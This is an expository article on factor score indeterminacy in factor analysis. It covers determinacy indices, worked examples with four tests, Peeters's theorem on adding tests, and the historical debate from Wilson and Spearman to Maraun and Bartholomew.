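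Early authors thought such differences would rarely matter. According to Oklahoma State University, several later studies found that they can be substantial, and the usual argument for sum scores, that they are more stable from sample to sample, may be weak. The dispute was still going on in 2024, when Widaman and Revelle commented on it in *Thinking About Sum Scores Yet Again, Maybe the Last Time*.

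Beauducel, Leue and Hilger (2016), in *Treating reflective indicators as causal-formative indicators*, object to both sums and weighted scores because the test results determine these scores, whereas in the factor model the factor determines the test results. They therefore recommend checking how well the scores themselves reproduce the correlations between the tests, even when the factor model fits. In the four-test example, the factor model fits perfectly, but the correlations implied by the regression score are all 35% too high (.65 instead of .48 for tests 1 and 2). This is a good reason not to treat the score as the factor, but the score may still predict the factor well.

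### Reporting determinacy

Grice (2001), in *Computing and evaluating factor scores*, found that most researchers did not know about factor score indeterminacy. Grice recommended that researchers report a factor's determinacy whenever they compute scores for it, and published programs for doing so. Waller (2023), in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*, found that few textbooks mentioned the problem even then. Waller provides R functions that turn one set of factor scores into others that fit the model equally well, so researchers can see how much the scores differ.

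Grice's formula for ρ² combines the estimated loadings with the observed correlations between the tests. The psychologist Alan Nicewander proposed using the correlations implied by the fitted model instead. The two versions agree if the model fits perfectly, but in a sample it never quite does. Beauducel and colleagues report that the version with observed correlations is more biased.

Part of the bias comes from inverting the observed matrix, because the inverse of a matrix that contains random error is too large on average. If the loadings were known and the scores were normal, using the sample covariance matrix would inflate ρ² by a factor of (n − 1)/(n − p − 2), where n is the number of people and p is the number of tests. With four tests and 100 people, the inflation is about 5%, which would turn .74 into .78. With 24 tests and 145 people, it is 21%, so a factor with a true ρ² of .85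 would have an average estimate above the maximum possible value of 1.

Personality Project's *Factor Score Indeterminacy estimates*, the documentation for a function in the R package psych, calls imperfect factor scores a "dirty little secret of factor analysis". From version 2.6.1, the package's exploratory factor analysis reports Nicewander's estimate by default, with Grice's as an option. In one of the documentation's examples, three tests measure each of two factors. The first factor has loadings of .8, .7 and .6 and a ρ² of .77. The second has loadings of .5, .4 and .3 and a ρ² of .38, so two versions of it can correlate at −.23.

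Even Nicewander's version depends on good estimates of the loadings. Beauducel and colleagues simulated populations of a million people with three factors, each measured by five tests that had only two possible answers, such as yes and no. A popular estimation method for such data calculates loadings for continuous variables assumed to underlie the answers. But researchers can only compute scores from the actual answers, which contain less information. With loadings of .4 and uncorrelated factors, the formula gave a correlation of .68 between the regression scores and the factor, but the real correlation was .60.

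In the worst case, the loadings were .8, the factors were correlated, and the fitted model left out some additional loadings. The formula gave a correlation of .98, but the real correlation was .78. Guttman's index would be .92 according to the formula but actually .22, so a researcher would think the factor was almost fully determined when its versions could be nearly unrelated. Beauducel and colleagues recommend using at least four answer categories, estimating the loadings by maximum likelihood or Bayesian methods, and correcting ρ² for sample size. Their correction would lower the estimate for Spearman's 22 boys from .95 to about .94.

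Another possible problem is that a test depends more on a factor for some people than for others. Beauducel, Hilger and Weide (2025) estimate individual loadings by leaving out one person at a time and seeing how the loadings change. In simulations, regression scores based on these individual loadings correlated more highly with the factor than ordinary regression scores did when loadings differed substantially between people. The method also improved the estimated determinacy of emotional stability in personality data, although the scores could not be compared with the true factor there.

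### The range of possible correlations

Psychologists often want to know how strongly a factor correlates with something outside the test battery, such as job performance. Let y be such a variable, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. We can split y in the same way as we split the factor into f̂ + u:

y = ŷ + v

Here ŷ is the best linear prediction of y from the tests, with variance R², and v is the prediction error. Neither u nor v correlates with any test, so the covariance of the factor with y is

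cov(f̂, ŷ) + cov(u, v).

The first term equals cov(f̂, y), which the observed correlations determine. The second term depends on which version of the factor we choose. Since u has variance 1 − ρ² and v has variance 1 − R², the correlation between the factor and y can be anywhere in the range

cov(f̂, y) ± √((1 − ρ²)(1 − R²)).

Steiger (1979) presented a theorem giving this range in *The Relationship between External Variables and Common Factors*. Schönemann and Steiger had written about the validity of indeterminate factor scores a year earlier.

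Suppose that job performance correlates .46, .35, .29 and .23 with the four tests. These values are proportional to the loadings, so ŷ is proportional to f̂, and the tests predict a quarter of the variance in performance (R² = .25). Then cov(f̂, y) = .861 × .5 = .43, and the second term can be anywhere within ±√(.259 × .75) = ±.44. The correlation between the factor and job performance can therefore be anything from −.01 to .87, so different versions of the factor predict anywhere from none to about three quarters of the variance in performance.

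The estimated scores do not have this problem, because they are weighted sums of observed tests. All three types correlate exactly .50 with job performance. Steiger concluded in 1994 that the determinate part of a common factor is a component, and that analysts naming a factor should look at the weights that produce f̂ as well as the loadings.

The range of possible correlations can be wide even when determinacy is high. If ρ² were .95, as in Spearman's data, and R² were still .25 with proportional predictions, the correlation could be anywhere from .29 to .68. The range shrinks to a point only if the tests predict either the factor or y perfectly.

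Haagen and Schönemann (1987), in *On the Use of Factor Scores for Prediction*, took this to an extreme with a numerical example in which intelligence factors perfectly predict any criterion, including the dates of Easter Sunday. A similar construction works with the four tests. Take the dates of Easter in different years, assign one to each person, remove whatever correlation they happen to have with the tests, and rescale the result to variance 1. Call this variable y and let

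f = f̂ + .509y.

This is a valid version of the factor, because .509y has the right variance and is uncorrelated with the tests. The factor alone correlates only .51 with y. But the factor score and the four remainders together determine the test scores, which give f̂ and then y = (f − f̂)/.509. Adding the part that the tests predict back to y gives the exact date of Easter. The factor model for the four tests does not rule out a connection between intelligence and Easter, though nobody thinks there is one.

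Laboratories in the physical sciences report measurements with their uncertainty, which includes more than random error. Psychologists could treat indeterminacy as this kind of uncertainty and report it with their results. Indeterminacy directly affects validity because it weakens the connection between a factor and the trait it is supposed to represent.

### Why structural equation models give a single value

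Structural equation models combine a factor model with equations relating the factors to each other and to outside variables. Researchers use them partly to correct for measurement error in the tests, which weakens observed correlations. In the job performance example, researchers using such a model would normally report a single correlation of .58 and not mention a range from −.01 to .87.

The single value comes from an added assumption about y. The model writes

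y = βf + ζ,

where ζ is uncorrelated with the factor and with the remainders of all four tests. The covariance of y with test i is then βλᵢ. Dividing the correlations of .46, .35, .29 and .23 by the loadings gives .58 each time. Versions of the factor with a different correlation violate the assumption. In the version that correlates .87 with performance, for instance, the remainder of test 1 has a covariance of .8 × (.58 − .87) = −.23 with performance.

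In effect, the model treats job performance as a fifth test. This determines the correlation between the factor and performance but not the factor scores, since ρ² rises only from .74 to .77. The factor's correlation with any other outside variable would again have a range of possible values unless the researcher made the same assumption about that variable.

A simpler approach is to compute factor scores first and then use them in an ordinary regression. The result depends on the type of score:

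| Score | Slope when the score predicts performance | Slope when performance predicts the score |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | .58 | .43 |
| Correlation-preserving | .50 | .50 |
| Bartlett | .43 | .58 |

The structural equation model gives .58 in both directions. Regression scores reproduce this value when the factor is the predictor, and Bartlett scores when it is the outcome. *Consistent Factor Score Regression* (2026) says structural equation modelling is widely regarded as the gold standard and asks whether a corrected form of factor score regression is better than the uncorrected one. Agreement with the structural equation model is evidence of accuracy only if the model's assumption about y is correct.

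The data can count against that assumption but cannot establish it. Suppose job performance correlated .60 with test 1 instead of .46, with the other correlations unchanged. The four ratios would no longer agree, so the model would not fit. One researcher might decide that performance also depends on something specific to test 1, and allow the remainder of that test to correlate with performance. The estimated correlation between the factor and performance would still be .58. Another might trust test 1 and allow the remainders of the other three tests to correlate with performance instead, which would give .60/.8 = .75. Both models reproduce every correlation exactly. The first is simpler because it adds one parameter instead of three, but choosing between .58 and .75 requires knowing what the tests have in common with the job.

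## Whether adding more tests removes the indeterminacy

A factor is indeterminate because the tests predict it imperfectly, so the obvious remedy is to add tests. With one factor, each test adds λ²/(1 − λ²) to the sum S, and ρ² = S/(1 + S). If every test loads .6, each adds .36/.64 = .5625, and p tests leave the following share of the factor's variance unexplained:

1 − ρ² = 1/(1 + .5625p).

| Tests | ρ² | Guttman's index | People on opposite sides of the average | Possible correlations with an outside variable |
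|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | .69 | .38 | 37% | ±.48 |
| 10 | .85 | .70 | 25% | ±.34 |
| 50 | .97 | .93 | 12% | ±.16 |
| 100 | .98 | .97 | 8% | ±.11 |

The fourth column gives the share of people who are above average on one version of the factor and below average on the other, for the two versions that differ most, assuming both are normally distributed. The last column shows how far the factor's correlation with an outside variable can lie from the middle of its range if the tests predict a quarter of that variable's variance. Doubling the number of tests in a large battery roughly halves the factor's unexplained variance, but halving the range takes about four times as many tests.

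The size of the tests' loadings matters as much as the number of tests. A test with a loading of .3 adds only .099 to S, so it takes 569 such tests to match 100 with loadings of .6.

Adding people does not reduce the indeterminacy, because each new person brings another free number. Johnson explains that a larger sample reduces the error in the estimated loadings, but the indeterminacy exists in the whole population. Adding tests still leaves one free number per person, since a person who takes 100 tests gives 100 equations in 101 unknowns, but it shrinks u, the arbitrary part of the factor. At loadings of .6, the standard deviation of u falls from .55 with four tests to .13 with a hundred.

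### From Piaggio to Peeters

Piaggio proved in 1933 that the arbitrary part of g approaches zero as the number of tests increases without limit. The paper's title refers to conditions for a g that is "real and unique except in sign". According to Peeters, H. Kestelman extended Piaggio's results to several uncorrelated factors in 1952, and Guttman extended them to correlated factors in 1955.

Adding tests without end removes the indeterminacy only if S also grows without limit. Suppose the first test loads .6 and each later test adds half as much to S as the one before. The loadings are then .6, .47, .35, .26 and so on. However many tests are added, S stays below 1.125, ρ² below .53, and Guttman's index below .06.

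Peeters's theorem covers any number of factors and allows some remainders to correlate. It has three main conditions:

- The number of factors stays fixed while the number of tests grows. (Peeters also allows it to increase, as long as it remains finite.)
- Each factor keeps a constant share of the tests as its indicators, meaning tests that load on it.
- The indicators do not fade. There is some positive number below which no indicator's strength falls, where strength is the loading divided by the square root of the unique variance if the remainders are uncorrelated.

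Peeters concludes that under these conditions the covariance matrix of the arbitrary parts, (Φ⁻¹ + ΛᵀΨ⁻¹Λ)⁻¹, shrinks to zero. Every ρ² and every Guttman index then approaches 1. The variances and correlations of the predictions f̂ approach those the model specifies for the factors, and the cone of possible factors narrows to a line. According to the theorem, this happens only with an infinite number of tests, so a finite battery always leaves some indeterminacy if every test has unique variance.

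For a single factor with uncorrelated remainders, the proof is short. If every indicator has a strength of at least φ, each adds at least φ² to S, so S grows at least in proportion to the number of indicators. The third condition is stricter than necessary here. If the first test added .5625 to S, the second half as much, the third a third as much, and so on, the strengths would fade to zero but S would still grow without limit. It would grow so slowly that a million tests would give a ρ² of only .89.

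With several factors, ρ² approaches 1 for every factor only if the battery also keeps gaining tests that distinguish the factors. Peeters's proof gets this condition from the fact that randomly directed columns of loadings become nearly perpendicular as they get longer, but columns from a real battery may not. Suppose the three verbal and three spatial tests from earlier are joined by any number of tests that draw equally on the two abilities. In the solution with a general factor and a contrast, the new tests have zero loadings on the contrast, so its ρ² stays at .53. In the solution with correlated abilities, all the new tests load on both abilities and the loadings do not fade, so the three conditions hold. But ρ² for each ability can never exceed .94, because each ability consists partly of the contrast.

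The determinacy of a second-order g has a similar ceiling. For the four primary factors from Browne's 24 tests, the ceiling is the ρ² of .79 and the index of .58 given earlier. More tests of the same four abilities can bring g up to this ceiling but not past it, because the primary factors are the indicators of g. Only additional primary factors would raise the ceiling. With nine, each loading .7 on g, it would be a ρ² of .90 and an index of .79. Peeters likewise expects higher-order factors to be poorly determined, since they usually have few indicators.

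### Estimating factors from very many tests

Peeters also proposes an estimation method for data with more variables than people, where standard maximum likelihood programs fail because they need a sample covariance matrix that has an inverse. The method starts with a guess at the unique variances and then repeats three steps:

1. Divide each variable by the square root of its estimated unique variance.
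2. Extract the strongest m dimensions of the rescaled data and convert them into loadings.
3. Subtract each variable's common variance, as implied by the new loadings, from its total variance to get a new estimate of its unique variance.

When the unique variances stop changing, the analyst can rotate the loadings and compute regression scores. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of variables, and the method does not assume a normal distribution. Earlier statisticians had abandoned similar procedures because of poor convergence. Peeters argues that convergence improves with many variables, because each added variable strengthens the common dimensions while the rest of the data stays bounded.

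As the number of tests grows without limit, the distribution of the scores also approaches the true distribution of the factors. If an ability were strongly skewed, a large enough battery would reveal it, whereas with four tests the skewness could be hidden in u. Adding tests does not settle the choice of rotation, because every rotated set of factors becomes determinate along with the original set. An analyst with a thousand tests still has to choose between uncorrelated and correlated abilities.

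The theorem leads to a partial check of how well the model fits real data. As the battery grows, the other tests become an almost perfect substitute for the factor, so any two tests should be almost uncorrelated once the analyst removes what the others predict. With loadings of .6, this partial correlation is .21 for four tests and .01 for a hundred. If a battery of a hundred tests fails this check, it does not fit the model well. But completely unrelated tests would also pass, so Peeters calls the condition necessary but not sufficient.

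Peeters has in mind data with hundreds or thousands of variables, such as high-resolution images, and doubts that the factor model suits ordinary psychological questionnaires. Peeters also warns against "blind" factor analysis, in which a researcher applies the method to whatever variables are available. The researcher needs a prior idea of what the variables are supposed to measure, because adding unrelated tests does not give any factor more indicators.

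### Defining a factor by an endless set of tests

Some psychometricians define a factor by the limit of infinitely many tests. They treat the tests in a battery as a selection from a behaviour domain, a conceptually defined and in principle endless set of tests, and the factor as what the whole domain has in common. McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, holds that an infinite domain of items defines an attribute uniquely, and that a function of those item scores measures it. McDonald considers behaviour domains an essential foundation for factor analysis and related test theories, and had already used the concept in the 1990s to reply to Michael Maraun, a critic of factor analysis.

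The simplest such function is an average. If every test in the domain loads .6, the average of p tests is

.6f + (e₁ + … + eₚ)/p.

The second term has a variance of .64/p, which goes to zero as the number of tests, p, grows, so the average divided by .6 approaches the factor. No part of a person's factor score is then left to be set arbitrarily, as by a coin toss. The score is a definite number that psychologists do not know exactly because they have given the person only some of the tests. The indeterminacy of a small battery becomes an ordinary sampling problem, like predicting someone's average on a thousand vocabulary items from a test of twenty.

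The definition seems to avoid any claim that the factor causes the test scores. But *Test Scores as Samples*, a chapter of *Frontiers of Test Validity Theory*, argues that the theory tacitly relies on minimal causal relationships, because otherwise there would be no reason to expect stable generalisations from a test score to the domain.

Steiger objects that nobody who assumes such a domain explains how to define it without circularity. If the domain of g contains all tests that measure g, one must already know what g is to say which tests belong. Constructing a domain mathematically is easy. One can make as many new "tests" as desired by multiplying any version of the factor, including one completed with coin tosses, by .6 and adding fresh random noise each time. These tests determine that version perfectly, but only because they were built from it.

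Defining the domain by content avoids the circularity of defining it by the factor, but it no longer guarantees that the tests fit the model. For example, there are infinitely many problems that ask for the sum of two whole numbers, and anyone can recognise one without referring to a factor. Whether a single factor accounts for all their correlations is an empirical question. Long sums might draw on memory more than short ones do, and Spearman's language exercises had already failed to fit a single factor.

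Steiger's other objection is that data analysts work with finite batteries. Mulaik suggested in 1990 that researchers run a series of studies, each adding new tests to see whether the earlier factors hold up. Steiger replies that even if the factors hold up, the latest battery determines them only as well as its own ρ² indicates. If they do not, the researcher can always say that the new tests came from the wrong domain or the new sample from a different population, and most such explanations are hard to test.

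This is a strong argument against using an imagined domain to excuse a small battery, but a weaker one against researchers who actually collect many good tests. If a series of studies went from four tests to a hundred, all loading .6 on a single factor, the index would rise from .38 to .97, and the remaining indeterminacy would matter much less. However, Johnson points out that there is no guarantee of finding such tests, and that assuming they exist adds to the theory. Johnson compares this to adding a claim to Newton's mechanics that the absolute velocity of the universe is zero. The claim would settle a question the original theory leaves open, but that theory gives no reason to accept it.

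### How different tests can lead to different factors

Even when new tests fit the model perfectly, they may not determine the factor the researcher started with. Johnson imagines that the four tests with loadings of .8, .6, .5 and .4 are mental rotation problems, in which people picture how an object looks after turning. A researcher adds a navigation test, in which people follow a description of a walk through a town and say which way they are facing. If the new test loads .6, all five tests fit a single factor, and Guttman's index rises from .48 to .55.

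Any variable that satisfies the model for five tests also satisfies it for the first four, so the fifth test has ruled out some of the original candidates. But the factor may now be a broader spatial reasoning ability instead of mental rotation. Johnson notes that if it is the same ability, the fifth test is new evidence about it, and if not, the researcher has switched to a theory about something else. The correlations fit both descriptions, and Johnson suggests there may be no fact of the matter about which is right.

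Mulaik and McDonald (1978), in *The Effect of Additional Variables on Factor Indeterminacy*, prove that adding even infinitely many tests does not remove the indeterminacy. If an infinite sequence of added tests fits a one-factor model together with the original battery, that sequence determines a unique factor. But another infinite sequence can fit the same battery equally well and determine a different factor.

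Suppose that one team adds endless navigation tests to the four rotation tests, and another team adds endless tests of quick visual comparison. Every added test loads .6. Unknown to the teams, the navigation tests depend on f̂ + u and the comparison tests on f̂ − u, where u is the coin-toss variable from earlier. Both teams find the following:

| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Loadings of the rotation tests | .8, .6, .5, .4 | .8, .6, .5, .4 |
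| Correlation between two added tests | .36 | .36 |
| Correlation of an added test with rotation test 1 | .48 | .48 |
| ρ² of the team's factor | 1 | 1 |

Each team could reasonably conclude that it had found the exact factor behind the rotation tests, and nothing in its own data would show that the other team had found a different one. The two factors correlate only .48, the lowest value that the four original tests allow.

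The incompatibility shows up if the same people take both kinds of added test. A navigation test and a comparison test would correlate .36 if they shared one factor, but here they correlate .6 × .6 × .48 = .17. A tetrad also fails, because the correlation between rotation tests 1 and 2 times the correlation between the two added tests is .48 × .17 = .08, while the correlation between test 1 and the navigation test times the correlation between test 2 and the comparison test is .48 × .36 = .17. Mulaik and McDonald also give a criterion for when added variables from different domains are compatible. Angelelli notes in *Extended Tetrad Analysis in Factor Modelling* that two sets can be incompatible even though they share reference variables, as the two teams' batteries share the rotation tests.

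Smaller disagreements take more tests to detect. If the teams' factors correlated .9, a navigation test and a comparison test would correlate .32 instead of .36, a difference that a sample of 145 people could not reliably detect. With 50 tests of each kind, the teams could correlate the two averages. That correlation would be .97 if the factors were the same and .87 if they correlated .9, and 145 people would be enough to tell these apart. If the factors turned out to differ, the teams would still have to decide on psychological grounds which of them, if either, to call mental rotation, because both fit the rotation tests equally well.

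## The dispute over whether a factor is one unknown variable or many

When infinitely many variables satisfy the model, it is unclear what a psychologist means by "the factor". The phrase could mean one particular variable whose values nobody knows, or any variable that meets the requirements. Psychometricians have argued about this on and off since 1928. Most accept the mathematics but disagree about what the word "factor" refers to.

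### Wilson and Spearman

Spearman visited Harvard around the time *The Abilities of Man* came out in 1927 and talked about the book at a dinner that Wilson attended. Wilson had just discovered indeterminacy and tried to explain that g might not be unique. According to Steiger, neither Spearman nor the other guests could follow the argument. Wilson pursued it by letter and then in print, starting with the 1928 review and continuing for more than a decade.

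The two exchanged notes in a journal in 1929, and Spearman returned to the uniqueness of g in 1933 and 1934. His main answer was that a single test correlating perfectly with g would make g unique. This is true when there is only one factor, but it does not determine which variable g is. In the four-test example, f̂ + u and f̂ − u are both versions of the factor, and either could be the fifth test. The five loadings would be .8, .6, .5, .4 and 1 in both cases, although the two versions correlate only .48 with each other. Nothing in the original four tests makes one more likely than the other.

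British mathematicians and statisticians joined the dispute in the 1930s. Piaggio's results on the two parts of g and on infinitely long test batteries, described earlier, date from these years. The statistician J. O. Irwin wrote on the uniqueness of g in 1932. In 1934 Thomson asked what "i", the indeterminate part, meant in an estimate of g. Irwin wrote a second paper in 1935, on indeterminacy "in the estimate of g". In his last paper on the subject, also in 1935, Piaggio offered approximate factors with no indeterminate part.

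The titles moved from the uniqueness of g to its estimation, which assumes that there is one g to estimate and no longer leaves open that there are many. Johnson quotes a later history in which Thomson wanted to minimise the error for any individual, provided that everyone's scores came from the same model. That aim, which is sensible if there is a true value to estimate, leads to the regression score f̂, which Peeters notes is commonly called the Thomson score. Thomson is unlikely to have been trying to protect Spearman, since the two also disagreed about whether test correlations showed a general factor. *A gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) describes that dispute as rather one-sided, with Thomson doing most of the attacking.

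### Two histories of the exchange

Steiger (1979), in *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930’s and the 1970’s Some Interesting Parallels*, writes that this discussion was somehow lost or forgotten as multiple factor analysis became popular. In a history published a year earlier, Steiger and Schönemann had called the neglect of the problem the most striking fact about it. They believed Wilson had raised a decisive objection and the field had moved on without answering it.

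Lovie and Lovie published a different account in 1995, based on the letters between Spearman and Wilson. They describe the two men gradually negotiating towards a common position. Steiger replied to this criticism the following year and pointed out that indeterminacy had repeatedly disappeared from basic textbooks.

The two accounts are partly about different things, since letters can show how far Spearman and Wilson came to understand each other but not what later students learned. The two also can't have settled everything, because in 1939 Wilson and Worcester were still objecting in print to attempts to remove the unknown part of g. "Forgotten" is too strong a word for the specialist literature, where Kestelman and Guttman both published on the problem in the 1950s and Emil Heermann published papers on its geometry and algebra in 1964 and 1966. It better describes what happened in textbooks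 and applied work. Thurstone's first book on multiple factors appeared in 1935, just as the British exchange was ending, and for the next generation of analysts the obvious problem was rotation.

### The revival in the 1970s

Schönemann's 1971 paper on the minimum average correlation revived the argument. In 1972, Schönemann and Ming-Mei Wang published further results and empirical examples to show how large the problem might be in practice.

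*The Measurement of Factor Indeterminacy* (McDonald, 1974) argues that a factor is "uniquely defined but numerically indeterminate", meaning that there is one factor but we cannot calculate its values. McDonald therefore rejected Guttman's index, which correlates two candidate versions of the factor, as inconsistent with the model's foundations in probability theory. If only one variable is the factor, the correlation between two candidates does not describe it. McDonald wanted to return to the measures that earlier writers had used, and found nothing disturbing in their results.

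The same battery can look good or bad depending on the measure. If ρ² is .5, the factor's multiple correlation with the tests is .71, which sounds respectable, but Guttman's index is zero, which sounds disastrous. The two measures contain the same information, since the index equals 2ρ² − 1. The multiple correlation suits someone who thinks there is one factor and wants to know how closely the tests predict it, while Guttman's index suits someone who thinks every version is a factor and wants to know how much the versions differ.

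In 1976, Bert Green also treated the controversy as a matter of predicting an unobserved score. Mulaik's paper of the same year took a middle position. He accepted Guttman's index as a measure of how uncertain we might be in picking the right interpretation of a factor, which assumes that many variables fit but one of them is right. He also showed that if two researchers find some versions more plausible than others, and choose independently but with the same preferences, their versions correlate at least ρ² on average.

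To see why, suppose that in the four-test example each researcher has an 80% chance of choosing f̂ + u and a 20% chance of choosing f̂ − u. They choose the same version 68% of the time and opposite versions 32% of the time, so the average correlation is

.68 × 1 + .32 × .482 = .834.

With a 50% chance of each, the average correlation falls to ρ² = .741. Shared preferences can only raise it. But if one school of psychologists always chooses f̂ + u and another always chooses f̂ − u, the correlation is always .482. Mulaik's result is therefore reassuring only for researchers who already have similar ideas about what the factor is.

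### One unknown variable

The British statistician David Bartholomew gave the most developed version of the single-variable view in 1981. According to Peeters, Bartholomew thought many psychometricians had wrongly treated the factor as an unknown parameter instead of a random variable. On this view, the model supplies a prior distribution for each person's factor score, which describes what we should believe about the score before seeing any test results. The test results update this to a posterior distribution, which describes what we should believe afterwards. Indeterminacy is then just the spread of the posterior, and analysts can deal with it by reporting that spread.

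For the four tests, suppose that the factor and the remainders are normally distributed and independent. The precision of a normal distribution is 1 divided by its variance, and precisions from independent sources of information add up. The prior has a precision of 1, and the tests together add the sum S = 2.864 from earlier, which makes 3.864. The posterior variance is therefore 1/3.864 = .259, the same as the variance of u, and the standard deviation is .509 for everyone, whatever their test scores. The posterior mean is the regression score f̂. For three people the results are:

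| Scores on the four tests | Posterior mean | 95% interval | Probability of an above-average factor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.11 | .12 to 2.11 | 99% |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −1.00 to 1.00 | 50% |
| −1, 0, 1, 2 | −.16 | −1.15 to .84 | 38% |

We can also compare the first two people. The difference between their factor scores has a posterior mean of 1.11 and a standard deviation of √(2 × .259) = .72, so the probability that the first person has more of the factor is about 94%. A psychologist selecting people for a job or a treatment could use this kind of probability.

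The calculation requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution as well as the correlations. If u came from a coin toss, the first person's factor score would be either .60 or 1.62, with equal probability. The posterior mean and variance would be the same as before, but an interval from .12 to 2.11 would misrepresent the possible scores. Johnson doubts that a Bayesian could put a prior on the unknown shape too, because it would have to include almost every distribution with a finite variance, and there is no obvious way to weight them without assuming the answer. Johnson adds that the shape could differ between two groups whose test scores and loadings matched perfectly. A study testing whether the groups have the same factor would then wrongly conclude that they do.

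### Many variables

Maraun named the two sides in 1996. The "posterior moment position" holds that there is one factor with a spread-out posterior distribution. The "alternative solution position", which Maraun defended, holds that a factor is any variable that meets the model's requirements, so when the model fits, infinitely many variables are factors of the tests.

Maraun argued that the model's equations determine whether a variable can justifiably be called a common factor of a set of tests. A variable is a factor of the four tests if it has the variance and covariances that the model requires. None of these requirements involves an ability or a cause. Maraun thought that people who speak of the one true factor bring in ideas from outside the model, such as the metaphor of a hidden thing that the tests detect.

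An equation such as x² = 4 works in the same way. Both 2 and −2 satisfy it, so both are square roots of 4. It would be a mistake to say that 4 has one square root of unknown sign and to give 2 and −2 a probability of 50% each. Those probabilities would make sense only if there were some further fact to be uncertain about, such as which of the two numbers a particular person had squared to get 4.

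### What would make one candidate the factor

A computer simulation provides a further fact of this kind. Suppose a program draws a factor score for each of 1,000 people from a normal distribution, multiplies it by the loadings, adds random remainders to produce four test scores, and then deletes the factor scores. Exactly one variable generated these data, so Bartholomew's description is clearly right here. If someone recovers the deleted file, about 95% of the people will have factor scores within their 95% intervals.

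Reversing the sign of u changes each person's factor score from f̂ + u to f̂ − u. The new variable satisfies the model as well as the deleted one, and the program would have produced the same test scores if it had drawn the new variable with the matching remainders. The deleted variable is special only because the program used it to produce the data, and we cannot tell from the test scores which variable it used.

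So the single-variable view needs an assumption about how the scores came about. *Latent variable theory* (2008) argues that hidden and observed variables differ only in how we know about them, because we can infer an observed variable from the data with certainty and a hidden one only with a risk of error. It explicitly ties this difference to the process that produced the data. If one variable in people's heads produced the four scores in the way the model describes, that variable is the factor, and a coin-toss version only imitates it by having the right correlations.

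The posterior calculation does not test this assumption. If many small causes had produced the same normally distributed scores without a general factor, the first person in the table would still get a mean of 1.11 and an interval from .12 to 2.11, but these numbers would not describe anyone's actual ability. This is the main weakness of the view that a factor is one unknown variable.

On the opposite view, the equations are the only criterion, so a variable made by tossing coins after everyone has taken the tests is as much a factor as any mental ability. Maraun would accept that. But most psychologists who use factor analysis want to know why people's scores correlate, and coins tossed afterwards cannot be the reason. They can reasonably say that their theory also contained a causal claim, which rules out the coin tosses. That claim would not settle the choice between, for example, mental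 speed and working memory capacity if both satisfied the equations, because both could have come before the tests.

We think this removes much of the disagreement. Maraun is right about the equations, and Bartholomew is right about a theory that adds a single cause to them. Whether such a theory is true of a given set of mental tests is an empirical question that the fit of the model does not settle.

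The two sides also agree on more of the numbers than they appear to. In any version of the factor where u is normally distributed and independent of the tests, 95% of people who score 1 on all four tests have factor values between .12 and 2.11. If we pair each of them at random with someone who scored 0 on all four, the person who scored 1 has the higher factor value in 94% of pairs. Bartholomew's probabilities are therefore correct as proportions for every such version, although the versions differ in which individuals make up the other 6%.

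### The replies of 1996

Maraun's paper appeared in *Multivariate Behavioral Research* with several rounds of replies, which Peeters describes as often sharply conflicting. Bartholomew defended the posterior view. Steiger wrote both a paper on common myths about indeterminacy and the reply to Lovie and Lovie. Mulaik objected that factor analysis is not just a model in pure mathematics, because scientists use it to make claims about the world. The psychologist William Rozeboom denied that the problem came from linguistic confusion. These last two replies address the core of Maraun's argument, which depends on separating the equations from what researchers want to say with them.

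McDonald objected that if indeterminacy is a reason to discard the factor model, then psychologists must also discard almost all the technology of psychological measurement, including item response theory. Item response theory is a family of models that relate the probability of a correct answer to a person's hidden ability, and large testing programmes use it to score exams.

McDonald was right that these models have the same indeterminacy. Consider a simplified case in which half of all people have high ability and half have low ability. High-ability people answer each question correctly 80% of the time, low-ability people 20% of the time, and the answers are otherwise independent. Four questions give these results:

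| Correct answers | Share of people | Probability of high ability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 22% | 94% |
| 2 | 15% | 50% |
| 1 | 22% | 6% |
| 0 | 21% | .4% |

Someone could randomly reassign every person to high or low ability, using the probabilities in the last column. The new variable would have exactly the same relationship to the answers as the original, but about 13% of people would have changed levels. The 15% of people with two correct answers would be equally likely to be assigned to either level.

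This shows that Maraun's argument covers far more than factor analysis, but not that it is wrong, since a whole field can share a mistake. Maraun seems to have accepted the wider conclusion. *Myths and confusions* (Maraun, 2003), an unpublished book-length manuscript, extends the criticism to latent variable models in general. It calls the idea that such models detect hidden variables a myth, and treats the models as generators of "replacement variates", new variables that stand in for the original ones.

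McDonald's own solution was to define the hidden variable by a behaviour domain, the endless set of possible tests described earlier. McDonald admitted that this would require psychologists to define their concepts more carefully than they usually do. Under this definition, a candidate is the factor if it agrees with the rest of the domain, which researchers could in principle check by giving more tests. Neither the equations alone nor a posterior distribution based on four tests provides such a check.

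### Whether the posterior view removes the indeterminacy

Peeters agrees with Bartholomew that analysts should report their uncertainty about factor scores, but argues that this doesn't solve the basic problem. A Bayesian program that draws a value for each person from the posterior distribution does the same thing as the earlier coin tosses, using a normal distribution instead of a coin. Each complete set of draws is another version of the factor, so the posterior distribution describes all the versions (or at least those with the assumed shape) without selecting any of them.

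Peeters also objects that the posterior mean, which is f̂, does not satisfy the model. A Bayesian can reasonably reply that the posterior mean summarizes the possible factor scores and need not have the properties of a factor score, just as the average roll of a die is 3.5, which is not a possible roll. The full posterior distribution does have the right variance, because the variance of the means and the variance around them sum to 1 (.741 + .259). The objection applies only to researchers who treat the posterior means as the factor itself, but most users of factor scores do this.

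Another of Peeters's arguments is less convincing. Peeters compares the scores at the upper end of everyone's 95% interval with those at the lower end. With the four tests, the upper ends are positive for about 88% of people and the lower ends for only 12%, so the two sets of scores seem to place people very differently. But each set shifts everyone's score from the middle of the interval by the same amount, so the order of the people does not change. It is also practically impossible for everyone's factor score to be at the upper end at once. If the errors are independent, their average over 1,000 people has a standard deviation of .509/√1,000 = .016, and the shift is about 60 times as large. Versions of the factor that satisfy the model all have the same average but differ in who is above it.

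Outside variables are a harder problem for the Bayesian. In the earlier example, the correlation between the factor and job performance could be anywhere from −.01 to .87. A Bayesian can put a prior on this correlation, such as a uniform distribution over the whole range. But every value in the range implies the same distribution of test scores and performance ratings, so once the observed correlations are known, further data cannot favour one value over another. The posterior stays uniform even with data from a million people. The answer becomes more precise only if the researcher adds an assumption, such as the one in structural equation models that gives .58. The Bayesian analysis is still useful, because it shows that the precision came from the assumption and not from the data.

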